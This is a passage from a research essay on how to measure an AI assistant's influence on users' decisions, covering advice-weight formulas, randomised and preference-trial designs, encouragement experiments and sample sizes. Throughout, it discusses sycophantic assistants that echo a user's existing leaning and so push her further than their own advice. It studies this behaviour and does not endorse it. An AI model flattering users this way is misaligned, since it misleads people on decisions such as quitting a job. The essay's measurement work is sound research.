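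The evidence about beliefs is better. Zhang and Rand also asked participants which party's supporters had done better at the task in an earlier study, and how sure they were. Democrats strongly favoured their own side, although supporters of the two parties had been almost equally accurate. The average answer was almost the same whether participants were offered one cent or $10 for a correct answer. Participants also accepted unwelcome feedback. When they learned that the other party's supporters had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons, they shifted their beliefs about 19 points in that party's favour.

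People can sincerely believe something because they wanted to believe it. Democrats may have come to think poorly of Republicans' judgement because they liked thinking so, and by the time of the experiment they would have believed it whatever the reward. Zhang and Rand acknowledge that they can't say how these beliefs formed. Their test can detect someone who rejects advice she knows is good, but not someone who has already convinced herself that it is bad.

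This affects what might help the woman with the letter. If she knows her father is right and doesn't want to admit it, reminding her how much is at stake might be enough. If she sincerely underrates him, she would benefit more from learning how often his past advice has been good.

### Which results show a wish at work

The table sorts the main experiments by whether participants had a reason to want a particular answer and whether the design could separate what they wanted from what they believed.

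| Experiment | Reason to want an answer | Separates wish from belief? | Source of the advice or news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Preferred candidate | Yes, but wishes not random; finds a bias | Polls |
| Coutts | $80 prize given at random | Yes; finds no bias | Computer signals |
| Mobius and colleagues | Flattering test result | Partly, through a neutral comparison | Test feedback |
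| Leib and colleagues | Higher pay for lying | No | Fixed text by a person or AI |
| Zhang and Rand | Dislike of the other party | Partly; points to belief | Another participant |
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | None | No | Scripted AI voice |
| Pálfi and colleagues | None | No | Cancer-risk calculator |

The best evidence that people give more weight to advice they want to hear comes from the election experiment, though the dice experiment gives good reason to doubt that they always do. The experiments with AI and algorithms provide much less evidence about the effect of wishes, and participants couldn't talk to the AI in any of them. Cheng and colleagues did use live chatbots, as did Conlon and Schwardmann, but neither team measured what people hoped to hear separately from what they already believed.

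## Why common measures misstate an assistant's influence

A survey would correctly record that the woman with the resignation letter followed the assistant's advice, but that wouldn't show whether the assistant influenced her. Its influence depends on what she would have done without the advice or with different advice. Nobody can observe that, so researchers measure things that are easier to record. Some of these measures exaggerate an assistant's influence and others hide it.

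### Following advice and agreeing with it

The follow rate is the share of people whose final decision matches the advice they received. Suppose 60 people lean towards resigning, an assistant tells all of them to resign, and 58 do. The follow rate is 97%. But if 56 of the 60 would have resigned anyway, the advice led to only two more resignations, an effect of about 3 percentage points. The high rates of advice-following that Luettgau and colleagues reported could overstate influence in the same way.

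A persuasive assistant can have a small effect if most people already plan to do what it recommends. Here, only four of the sixty were going to stay, so it had few people to persuade. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) adjusts for this when it has data from a separate group without AI. It divides the change in decisions by the share of that group whose decisions differed from the AI's advice, which in this example gives 2/4, or 50%. The same sixty people therefore give 97%, 3 points or 50%, depending on the measure.

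Two rules also distort the adjusted figure. When everyone in the comparison group already agrees with the AI, *Beyond AI advice* records an acceptance rate of zero, which lowers the average even though nobody could have been persuaded. It also records zero when people move away from the advice, which raises the average because chance movements towards the advice still count.

Researchers who study many decisions per person often report an agreement fraction, the percentage of decisions that match the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and eight used this measure. The agreement fraction can't distinguish people who changed their minds from people who agreed with the AI all along.

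Agreement rates overstate an assistant's influence even more when the assistant adapts to the user. Suppose 60 of 100 people are leaning towards leaving their jobs and 40 towards staying, and none of them will change their minds. An advisor who tells everyone to leave gets 60% agreement, while an assistant that repeats each person's leaning gets 100%. The assistant looks more influential, although neither has influenced anyone.

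Measures of over-reliance can have the same fault. Under the traditional definition, people rely on the AI too much if they give a wrong answer, receive the same wrong answer from the AI and stick to it. Ten of the 22 studies use newer measures that count only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. These are better for testing whether people accept corrections, but they leave out cases where the two agreed, so they can't show whether agreement makes people more likely to go ahead with their original answer.

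### Change from before to after

A researcher could ask people which way they lean before the chat, then check whether they change their minds. Suppose 100 people lean towards resigning. Without a chat, 70 resign and 30 change their minds. After a chat with an agreeing assistant, 90 resign. This measure misses the 20 extra resignations because those people did what they were already leaning towards.

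The assistant raised resignations by 20 points, because 20 more people would have changed their minds without it. Looking only at the chat group hides this effect. In that group, 100 people favoured resigning beforehand and 90 did it, a shift of 10 points away from both their leaning and the advice, so the assistant seems to have had no effect or even to have put a few people off.

A before-and-after comparison is accurate only if people would otherwise have kept their initial answer. That is especially unsafe to assume when the assistant agrees with them, because people who already lean toward its answer can't switch to it. Such an assistant influences people largely by keeping them from acting on doubts they would otherwise have acted on.

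How much people change their answers after seeing advice can also exaggerate its influence, because people may improve an answer simply by looking at the question again. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people on a university course play a city manager. Participants forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme, saw a recommendation and then forecast again. The researchers attributed the recommendation to the city's own "enterprise" AI, a personal AI or a human expert, but they had set all the numbers in advance.

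In the first block of rounds, the average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6. The advice probably had some effect, but Liu and Sinchaisri point out that they can't say how much of the improvement it caused, because no group went without advice. Participants also had a reason to think harder the second time, as the final forecast counted for 75% of the score and the first for 25%.

### Asking people whether the advice influenced them

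People may not know how much advice has influenced them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, tested this with the trolley problem, the question of whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They had found that ChatGPT, released two weeks earlier, sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They randomly assigned participants to read one of these answers, then asked them for their own judgment and whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

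People's judgments shifted towards whichever answer they had read, yet 80% said they would have made the same judgment anyway. On its own, that figure could be accurate, because advice can shift a group's average without changing most people's minds. But chance decided who read which answer, so the judgments people said they would have made without the advice should have been about the same in both groups. Instead, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have approved of it anyway. In three of four comparisons, the advice affected these imagined judgments as much as the real ones.

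Krügel and colleagues' analysis has a weakness, though, because it includes only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could later identify both their advisor and the advice. If people tend to misremember advice as agreeing with them, this rule would remove many who had rejected it. The match between advice and judgment would then look too close in the remaining sample, for both the real and the imagined judgments.

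There is also less direct evidence that people underestimate AI's influence. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four Amazon products after reading the description. Participants rated them again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. They ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, although the summaries sometimes changed their ratings more. Wang and colleagues infer that people often don't recognise the summaries' influence. But people can find reviews more helpful and still know that a summary swayed them.

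Ratings of trust or quality are also a poor measure of influence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice. The paper's own experiment therefore separately measures people's opinion of the AI, whether they recognised its influence, and how their decisions changed.

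People evidently notice something about the kind of help they get from an AI, so self-reports have some value. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants said after each case whether the AI had influenced their thinking in any of eight ways. Those who saw a recommended treatment were more likely than those who saw other kinds of AI advice to say that it had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. It is much harder for people to know whether they would have chosen a different treatment without the advice.

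### Weight of advice when the advisor agrees

The formula for the weight of advice divides by the difference between the advice and the first answer. If the two are equal, the difference is zero and the weight is undefined. If they are close, the weight can take extreme values. Someone who first answers 100, receives advice of 102 and ends at 105 has a weight of (105 − 100)/(102 − 100) = 2.5. Ending at 97 would give a weight of −1.5.

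Researchers often deal with this by dropping cases where the advice is very close to the judge's own answer and truncating the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. This does little harm in an experiment where the advice is usually some way from the judge's answer. But a sycophantic assistant will often give a number at or near the user's own, and this method excludes those cases.

Truncation also distorts some of the remaining cases. Suppose the woman puts her chance of finding a comparable job at 60%, the assistant says 62%, and she leaves thinking it is 75%. If the chat caused this, the assistant's agreement pushed her well beyond its own estimate, as people worried about sycophancy would predict. Truncation reduces her weight from 7.5 to 1, the same weight she would have if she had adopted the assistant's figure.

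A weight of zero can also be misleading, because advice can make people more confident without changing their answer, as Schultze and colleagues found. If the woman keeps her estimate at 60% but stops worrying that the true figure might be 20%, she may resign because of the advice even though its weight is zero.

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, write that ratios of this kind "pose several measurement problems", and recommend estimating the weight by regression. In the form that Rebholz (2023) gives for a single piece of advice, the equation is

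final answer = w × advice + (1 − w) × first answer + error

where the weight w can vary between people and tasks. There is no division, so close advice no longer produces absurd values. But if the advice equals the first answer, the right-hand side is just the first answer plus error, whatever w is. The regression can keep such cases, but it learns nothing from them about the weight, and treats any change in the person's answer as error.

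### Declining, adopting or compromising

An average weight can also hide a mixture of people who decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Himmelstein and Budescu treat this choice as the first of two stages. Only a judge who compromises goes on to the second stage, which is deciding how far to move. For a group,

average weight = share who adopt + share who compromise × average weight among those who compromise

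People who decline add nothing to the sum, so the average depends heavily on how many of them there are.

When people base a choice on an estimate, the mix of individual responses behind an average weight matters a great deal. Suppose 100 people each put their chance of finding a new job at 40%, an assistant says 60%, and each will resign if their final estimate is above 50%. If all of them move 40% of the way to the assistant's figure, they end at 48% and nobody resigns. If 40 adopt the assistant's figure and 60 keep their own, 40 people resign. The average weight on the assistant's estimate is 0.4 in both cases.

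Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to the data on European capitals from Schultze and colleagues, where advice very close to the judge's own estimate received little weight. They found that the low weight came mainly from people who did not change their estimates at all. In their own forecasting data, people were more willing to adopt an algorithm's advice than a person's when the forecast was for the distant future, a difference that had not shown up in earlier analysis.

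Between 46% and 60% of the product ratings that Wang and colleagues collected stayed the same after people read the AI summary, depending on the question and on whether the summary and the reviews agreed. When the two agreed, the odds of a rating changing were about 40% lower after the summary than after the reviews. Among people who did change their rating, the size of the change did not differ detectably between the two. Some people whose rating stayed the same may have changed their opinion slightly, since a five-point scale can't register small changes.

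### Two weights from the same forecasts

Researchers who agree on what to measure can still get different answers depending on how they average it. Liu and Sinchaisri used two ways of summarising the rounds in which participants saw one source of advice.

| Supposed source of the advice | Pooled weight | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
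| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

For the second column, they calculated the weight of advice in each round and averaged the results. They left out rounds with gaps of less than five units and truncated the weights. Neither step explains the difference between the columns, because all 138 rounds with personal AI had gaps of at least five units and the average was 0.41 with or without truncation.

The pooled weight is the single value of w that best fits all the rounds together, in the sense of minimising the sum of

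[(final − first) − w × (advice − first)]²

This is also an average of the weights in the individual rounds, but each round counts in proportion to the square of the gap between first forecast and advice (see the appendix). Suppose a participant moves 2 units towards advice 10 units away, a weight of 0.2, and 18 units towards advice 30 units away, a weight of 0.6. The ordinary average of the two weights is 0.4. In the pooled calculation, the second round counts nine times as much as the first, so the result is (0.2 + 9 × 0.6)/10 = 0.56.

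The pooled weight for personal AI is higher because participants tended to move a larger share of the way toward the advice when it was far from their own forecast. Perhaps the forecasts furthest from the advice were ones they knew were little more than guesses.

The choice of method also reverses the ranking, with enterprise AI first in one column and last in the other. The data don't support either ranking very well. None of the differences in the second column is distinguishable from chance, and the intervals around the pooled weights overlap widely. Participants also received different forecasting tasks with each source, in the same order for everyone. The ordinary average better describes how participants treated advice in a typical round, while the pooled weight is more informative about the rounds where advice could change the forecast most.

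Both columns describe advice that appeared on the screen automatically. In a later block, participants could get the personal AI's recommendation only by typing a code before time ran out. With a four-character code and ten seconds, they saw the advice in 51% of rounds. With a ten-character code and eight seconds, they tried to get it in 42% of rounds and saw it in 20% of all rounds. If they gave the advice a weight of 0.41 whenever they saw it, its average weight over all rounds would be about 0.21 with the short code and 0.08 with the long one.

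Participants also differed widely in how often they used the personal AI. Over the ten rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 never saw its advice and three saw it every time. A weight calculated only from people who consult an assistant is a poor measure of its influence on everyone who could consult it.

### What asking for a first answer does

The weight of advice and the before-and-after change can be measured only if people answer before they get advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure. But asking for an answer first may change how people treat the advice.

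In *Pushing away from representative advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) reported five studies comparing people who guessed before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one in which 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph. Half guessed before receiving advice, and the other half received the advice before seeing the photograph. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, so it was generally sensible. People who received it first had less confidence in it and tended to adjust away from it, and fewer of them gave final guesses close to it.

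The people who guessed first felt confident and followed the advice if it nearly matched their guess, but tended to ignore it if it was very different. Asking for a first answer may therefore increase people's tendency to favour advice that agrees with them, which makes it harder for researchers to measure how strong that tendency normally is.

In another study, 1,232 people received advice that was sometimes far too high or too low. Those who saw it before the photograph stayed closer to the bad numbers and were less accurate. Answering first made people more receptive to good advice and less receptive to bad, so researchers cannot apply one simple correction to every weight they measure. Kämmer and colleagues, by contrast, report that people who have already made an estimate generally end up further from the advice. The results may differ because Rader and colleagues often gave people a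 median, which many first guesses would have been close to anyway.

People may also form an answer without being asked. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, had students estimate the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates. In one study, students who could see the name of the food gave their own estimate first and kept it unchanged in 52.5% of cases. A second study did not ask for a first estimate. The average error was almost the same in both studies (76.2 and 76.0 calories).

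This result fits Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's suggestion that knowing just the name of the food might be enough for people to form a private estimate and favour advice near it. The evidence is only indirect, because the two figures come from separate studies with different students, and people can make equally large errors for different reasons.

The effort people put into their first answer may also matter. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people gave their own answer before seeing an AI's suggestion, and those who spent longer on that answer were less likely to change it. The extra time may have made them more committed to it, or people who already cared about being right may have taken longer.

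The woman had drafted her letter before she consulted the assistant, so asking which way she was leaning would probably change little. The question could matter more for someone only vaguely unhappy at work. Asking that person to choose between staying and leaving may create the leaning the study is supposed to measure.

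## Which studies can isolate an assistant's influence

After the woman with the resignation letter resigns, her family might ask whether the assistant influenced her. They could mean any of three questions, and researchers need a different comparison to answer each. Would she have resigned without an assistant to ask? Would she have resigned if it had told her to stay? Would she have received different advice if she had worded her question neutrally or asked someone else?

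| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| What does access to an assistant change? | People who consult it and people who decide without it |
| What does the direction of its advice change? | People with the same leaning who receive opposite recommendations |
| What does the user's wording change? | People who read the reply to their own question and people who read the reply to a neutral version of it |
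| What does the user's choice of source change? | People who use the source they prefer and people with the same preference who use another |

In every row, researchers have to assign people to groups at random. Otherwise, the groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the advice.

### Deciding with and without an assistant

Researchers can answer the first question with a no-chat control group, and they learn more if they record people's leanings first, as Conlon and Schwardmann did. The measured effect depends on what the control group does instead of chatting. In an online experiment, people without a chat usually decide straight away. At home, the woman might phone her father or open a different assistant. If 30% of a control group consult an assistant of their own, and it affects them as much as the study's assistant affects the people assigned to it, the measured effect will be 30%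 too small.

A chat also takes time and may be pleasant, whatever advice it contains. The control chats about hobbies in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues account for this, but these chats can't replace a group with no assistant.

Researchers can save money by having each person make some decisions with an assistant and some without, but an argument from one chat may affect a later decision that is supposed to be free of AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes these trials from those that keep each person in one condition throughout. It also addresses whether studies measure effects that change with repeated use. By the fiftieth chat, for example, a person may have learned to discount the assistant's praise or come to rely on it.

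### Assigning the recommendation at random

Researchers can measure the effect of the advice's direction by recording each person's leaning and then randomly assigning what the assistant recommends. If the assistant chose its recommendation after reading the user's message, it would mostly agree with the user's leaning, leaving too few disagreements to compare.

Suppose that 85% of people who lean towards resigning do so when the assistant supports them, and 65% do when it opposes them, a difference of 20 percentage points. If 80% of a group with the same leaning resign without chatting with the assistant, then support added 5 points and opposition took away 15. Without that group, researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from support and how much from opposition, which was the problem with Cheng and colleagues' comparison.

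The arguments for one option may also be better than those for the other, and people do respond to the quality of moral advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) recounts that when Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its advice, people seldom adopted poorly justified advice. Researchers can partly solve this problem by giving each recommendation to people who lean either way. The same argument for staying then goes to some people who want to stay and some who want to leave, so its quality can't explain any difference in how much it sways them. The difference could still come from what they believe rather than what they want, so researchers should ask about both beforehand.

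The main objection to this design is that it would be unethical to decide at random whether an assistant urges someone to give up her salary. Herdağdelen and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their study of data analysts by randomising only between defensible options. The same rule would work for a woman whose case for leaving her job is about as strong as her case for staying, but not for one with no savings and no other job offer.

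### A neutral version of the same question

Comparing the replies to a user's own question and to a neutral one would show how much of the advice she produced herself. The following design is a proposal:

1. Participants say which way they are leaning, which answer they hope for, and how things stand on a short list of relevant facts, such as their savings and other job offers.
2. They write to the assistant in their own words.
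3. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study rewrites the message. The new version omits the leaning, asks about both options and includes the facts on the list.
4. The assistant answers both versions, and chance decides which reply the participant reads.
5. The participant decides, ideally about something real.

Everyone has to complete the list of facts, because its questions alone might remind the woman that she has no savings. If only the neutral group completed it, researchers couldn't tell the effect of the reminder from the effect of the assistant's reply.

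Before recruiting anyone to read the replies, researchers could measure how often the two versions lead to different recommendations. If the recommendations differ in 20% of cases, and half of the people in those cases would do whatever the reply recommends, wording changes 10% of decisions. If they differ in only 2% of cases, wording can change at most 2% of decisions through the recommendation, though it could still affect others through emphasis or which facts the assistant mentions.

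A further comparison would separate the effects of each part of the rewriting. One version could remove only the stated leaning, another could also balance the question, and a third could add the missing facts. A company would then see which of the three changes matters most.

The design works best for a single reply. In a longer conversation, the woman would soon notice that the assistant was answering a question she hadn't asked. Rewriting each of her messages would avoid some of the confusion, but the conversation would become less and less like one she might have had on her own.

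### How much of a gap is selection

If people who use agreeable assistants act on their leanings more often, the assistant may be influencing them, or people already determined to act may prefer agreeable assistants. The table shows what share of people would act on their leaning after using an agreeable or a neutral assistant from a hypothetical company that offers both.

| Which assistant people prefer | After the agreeable one | After the neutral one | Difference |
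|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Neutral | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

If everyone uses the assistant they prefer, the company's usage logs, linked to what people later did, contain only the 80% and the 55%. The gap between them is 25 points, but if the first group had used the neutral assistant, 70% of them would still have acted on their leaning. So

25 = (80 − 70) + (70 − 55) = 10 points of influence + 15 points of selection

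Selection here means the difference between the two groups when both use the neutral assistant. Comparing the groups when both use the agreeable assistant instead gives 5 points of influence and 20 of selection. Both calculations are correct. The first gives the effect of making the agreeable assistant neutral, and the second gives the effect of moving the company's other users to the agreeable assistant.

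An experiment that assigns assistants without asking about preferences would give the average of the two effects, which is 7.5 points if the groups are the same size. That average is too low for the people who would choose the agreeable assistant and too high for everyone else.

### Recording a preference, then assigning a source

Political scientists faced this problem when studying whether partisan news polarises its audience or merely attracts people who already disagree. *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018) describes a design in which participants first say which source they would choose. After some unrelated questions, researchers randomly place them in one of two groups. Participants in one group choose a source freely, and those in the other receive one at random. The assigned group shows how each source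 affects people with each preference, and the free-choice group shows whether people choose what they said they would.

With only two sources, researchers don't need to ask participants which one they prefer. In the example above, suppose half of the free-choice group pick the neutral assistant, and 55% of those who pick it act on their leaning. In the group assigned to the neutral assistant, 62.5% act on their leaning overall. Half of that group would have chosen the neutral assistant anyway, and they account for 27.5 of those percentage points (half of 55%). The other half must account for the remaining 35 points, so 70% of them act on their leaning. With three sources, this subtraction leaves two unknown groups instead of one, so stated preferences become useful.

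*Persuading the Enemy* (De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019) used the full design with 7,298 Americans. The choices were a Fox News article opposing marijuana legalisation, a nearly identical MSNBC article supporting it, and an article about food shopping. Participants then answered ten questions about drug policy, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

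In the free-choice group, people who preferred and read Fox News scored 0.16 higher than people who preferred and read MSNBC. In the assigned group, reading Fox News instead of MSNBC raised scores by about 0.035 among people who preferred Fox News and by 0.018 among people who preferred MSNBC, and the second effect was not statistically significant. By the same arithmetic as before, the articles' influence accounts for only 0.02 to 0.035 of the 0.16 gap, and selection accounts for the rest. If both groups had read the other side's article, the gap would have shrunk to about 0.10.

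One article had its largest effect, 0.04, on people who would rather have read about food shopping. Similarly, in AI studies that assign everyone a chatbot, much of the effect could come from people who would never have asked it for advice.

However, what the experiment measures as selection can include the media's earlier influence. Someone who has watched Fox News for ten years arrives with opinions it may have helped to form, and in the experiment, those opinions all count as selection. Likewise, a woman who has complained about her manager to an agreeable assistant every evening since spring may already lean towards resigning because of those conversations.

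### When stated preferences mislead

In the marijuana study, between 81% and 84% of people in the free-choice group picked the source they had named earlier. The others may react differently to the news, and nobody knows who they are in the assigned group. When De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues made no assumption about how such people would react, none of the effects remained statistically significant. Under a milder assumption, the estimate for people who preferred the shopping article could be zero if the average opinions of those who named a source and those who chose it differed by only 0.02. The evidence that these articles persuaded people is therefore less secure than the evidence that most of the gap came from selection.

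Knox and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier experiment with 3,023 Americans and television clips. Some participants said they would choose a political show from the other side. When assigned that show, they seemed to like it less than entertainment, even though they had said they would choose it. But in the free-choice group, 22% of those who stated this preference chose something else. After accounting for this, Knox and colleagues couldn't tell whether the effect was positive or negative.

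The clearest result concerned people who preferred shows from their own side. Of those assigned such a show, 74% said they were likely to discuss it with a friend, compared with 48% of those assigned the other side's show and 42% of those assigned an entertainment show. The result held even without assuming that stated preferences were accurate.

The design also assumes that a source has the same effect whether people choose it or are assigned it, which may be wrong for AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then assigned one at random. Among the 944 people analysed, who had five-minute conversations, participants rated the AI above the human listener only if they had asked for the AI. Yet another model rated the AI's replies as equally empathic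 whether or not people had asked for it.

Perhaps people who prefer humans get less from an AI. But some may have been annoyed at being offered a choice and then denied it, and they might have liked the AI more if nobody had asked. Leaving out the question for a random subset of participants would help separate these explanations. Shi and colleagues measured ratings and future preferences, not decisions based on advice, so their experiment doesn't show whether choosing an AI makes its advice more influential.

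The study does show that preferences can change quickly. After the conversation, 70.1% of people who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. If choices shift this much in practice, some of what looks like selection in later usage logs will be the effect of earlier conversations.

Users may also refuse their assignment. The woman could close the neutral assistant and return to the one she likes. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) proves that researchers can still estimate an effect if everyone who refuses an assignment goes back to the favourite they named. But the estimate covers only people who would accept the alternative, and leaves out those most attached to their favourite.

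### Usage logs and random encouragement

Usage logs are good evidence of what people ask, whether they ask again and what the assistant replies. They can also show who introduced an idea. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, analysed the logs of a chatbot that patients at a Chinese hospital could use before an appointment. Patients mentioned general medication in 11.4% of their messages, while the chatbot raised it in 58.9% of its replies. The chatbot attached a caution to most mentions of medication but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time they came up.

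Logs usually end before the decision and contain nothing about people who didn't use the assistant. Linking logs to later decisions shows what users decided, but it doesn't provide a comparison group. At the hospital, patients who used the chatbot were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital. If they had received fewer prescriptions than other patients, the reason might have been that they were healthier.

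Chen and colleagues could do better because chance decided which patients received a link to the chatbot and a message encouraging them to use it. Patients used it before 17.1% of the visits for which they had received the link. Across all those visits, including the ones where nobody opened the chatbot, the share ending in a prescription was 4.6 points lower than in the control group, where it was 87%. If the link affected only patients who used the chatbot, the whole reduction must have come from them:

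effect of using the chatbot = effect of the offer / increase in use = 4.6 / 0.171 ≈ 27 points

The same calculation gives an increase of 16 points in diagnostic testing. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer-service staff, sets out three conditions for such estimates. The offer must increase use, it must affect outcomes only through use, and it must not make anyone less likely to use the assistant. The first and third clearly hold at the hospital, because patients in the control group couldn't open the chatbot. The estimate also requires that one patient's use not affect other patients, and Chen and colleagues found no sign that doctors treated their remaining patients differently.

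The second condition is less certain. A message about preparing for an appointment might lead a patient to think of questions without ever opening the chatbot. If that alone lowered prescriptions by one point, the estimated effect of using the chatbot would fall from 27 points to 21, because dividing by 0.171 multiplies any direct effect by about six. Patients also sent only 1,192 messages across 956 visits, and it would be surprising if little more than one message per visit lowered prescriptions by 27 points. Sending the control group a reminder to prepare, without the link, would be a good check.

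Random encouragement reveals an assistant's effect on people who use one if encouraged and wouldn't otherwise. The woman with the letter consulted hers without encouragement, so her decision would be the same in both groups, and even a perfect version of this experiment would reveal little about her. To study habitual users, researchers would have to vary which assistant they get or persuade some of them to do without one.

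The hospital experiment also can't separate the effect of having a chatbot from the effect of which way its advice leaned. Prescriptions fell and tests rose, as one would expect if patients took the chatbot's advice to their doctors, but no group had a chatbot that leaned the opposite way. Chen and colleagues didn't record what patients wanted. A patient who hoped to avoid medication may have welcomed the warnings, while one who came for antibiotics may have ignored them.

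### Sample sizes and real stakes

Isolating influence takes many participants. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290 people per group to detect the difference between 80% and 70% in the earlier example, and about 1,530 per group for the difference between 60% and 55%. Showing that the agreeable assistant has a larger effect on people who prefer it would take around 2,700 people in each of four groups, or nearly 11,000 altogether.

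Who ends up in each group also depends on what people like. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues tried offering several entertainment options, but so many people chose entertainment that the study would have become too expensive. Encouraging people to use an assistant is even more expensive when few of them respond. With 17% take-up, researchers need roughly 35 times as many participants as they would if everyone offered the assistant used it.

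Small stakes make large samples affordable, but they also make participants less likely to badly want a particular answer. Studying real decisions brings back the ethical problem. Some medical trials avoid it by randomising only patients who have no preference between treatments, or who agree to accept either. In a study of AI advice, including only people with no preference would exclude those with a favourite assistant, who may be the people that assistant influences most.

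A better compromise might be to recruit people who already plan to consult an assistant about whether to resign, and randomly give them either its ordinary version or a more even-handed one. Nobody would receive deliberately bad advice. Researchers could check months later whether people had resigned and whether they regretted their decision. This would measure how a less agreeable assistant affects actual users, but not whether they would have been better off without any assistant.

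### Testing assistants in live conversations

Most tests of assistants send a fixed set of prompts and grade the replies. These tests are cheap to run and treat every model alike, but the researchers decide in advance what the user mentions. A test prompt about resigning would probably include the woman's savings, while her own message might not, so an assistant that gives excellent advice in the test could still advise her poorly.

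In medicine, for example, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models, which get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, could help 1,298 members of the public with medical decisions (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. The researchers conclude that existing benchmarks and simulated conversations fail to predict the problems that human users introduce. The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues is a simpler case, since the model suggested donating far less in live chats than when asked in isolation.

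A chatbot's replies to fixed prompts can help predict users' decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration in its first reply to a prewritten message if the consideration favoured the user's leaning, and 29 points more likely over whole conversations. In tasks where first replies were more supportive of the user's leaning, the decisions of people with opposite leanings converged less. But most participants sent the prewritten message unchanged, so the fixed test probably looked more accurate than it would be for people who write their own.

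Replaying real users' messages to a new model is more realistic than inventing prompts, and Anthropic has tested models this way. But the later messages were written in reply to the old model. If the new assistant had asked the woman about her savings, she would have written something else. Developers could use fixed prompts and replays to find models that agree too readily, then test the most promising versions with live users, recording what they decide and comparing it with the decisions of a control group that doesn't chat.
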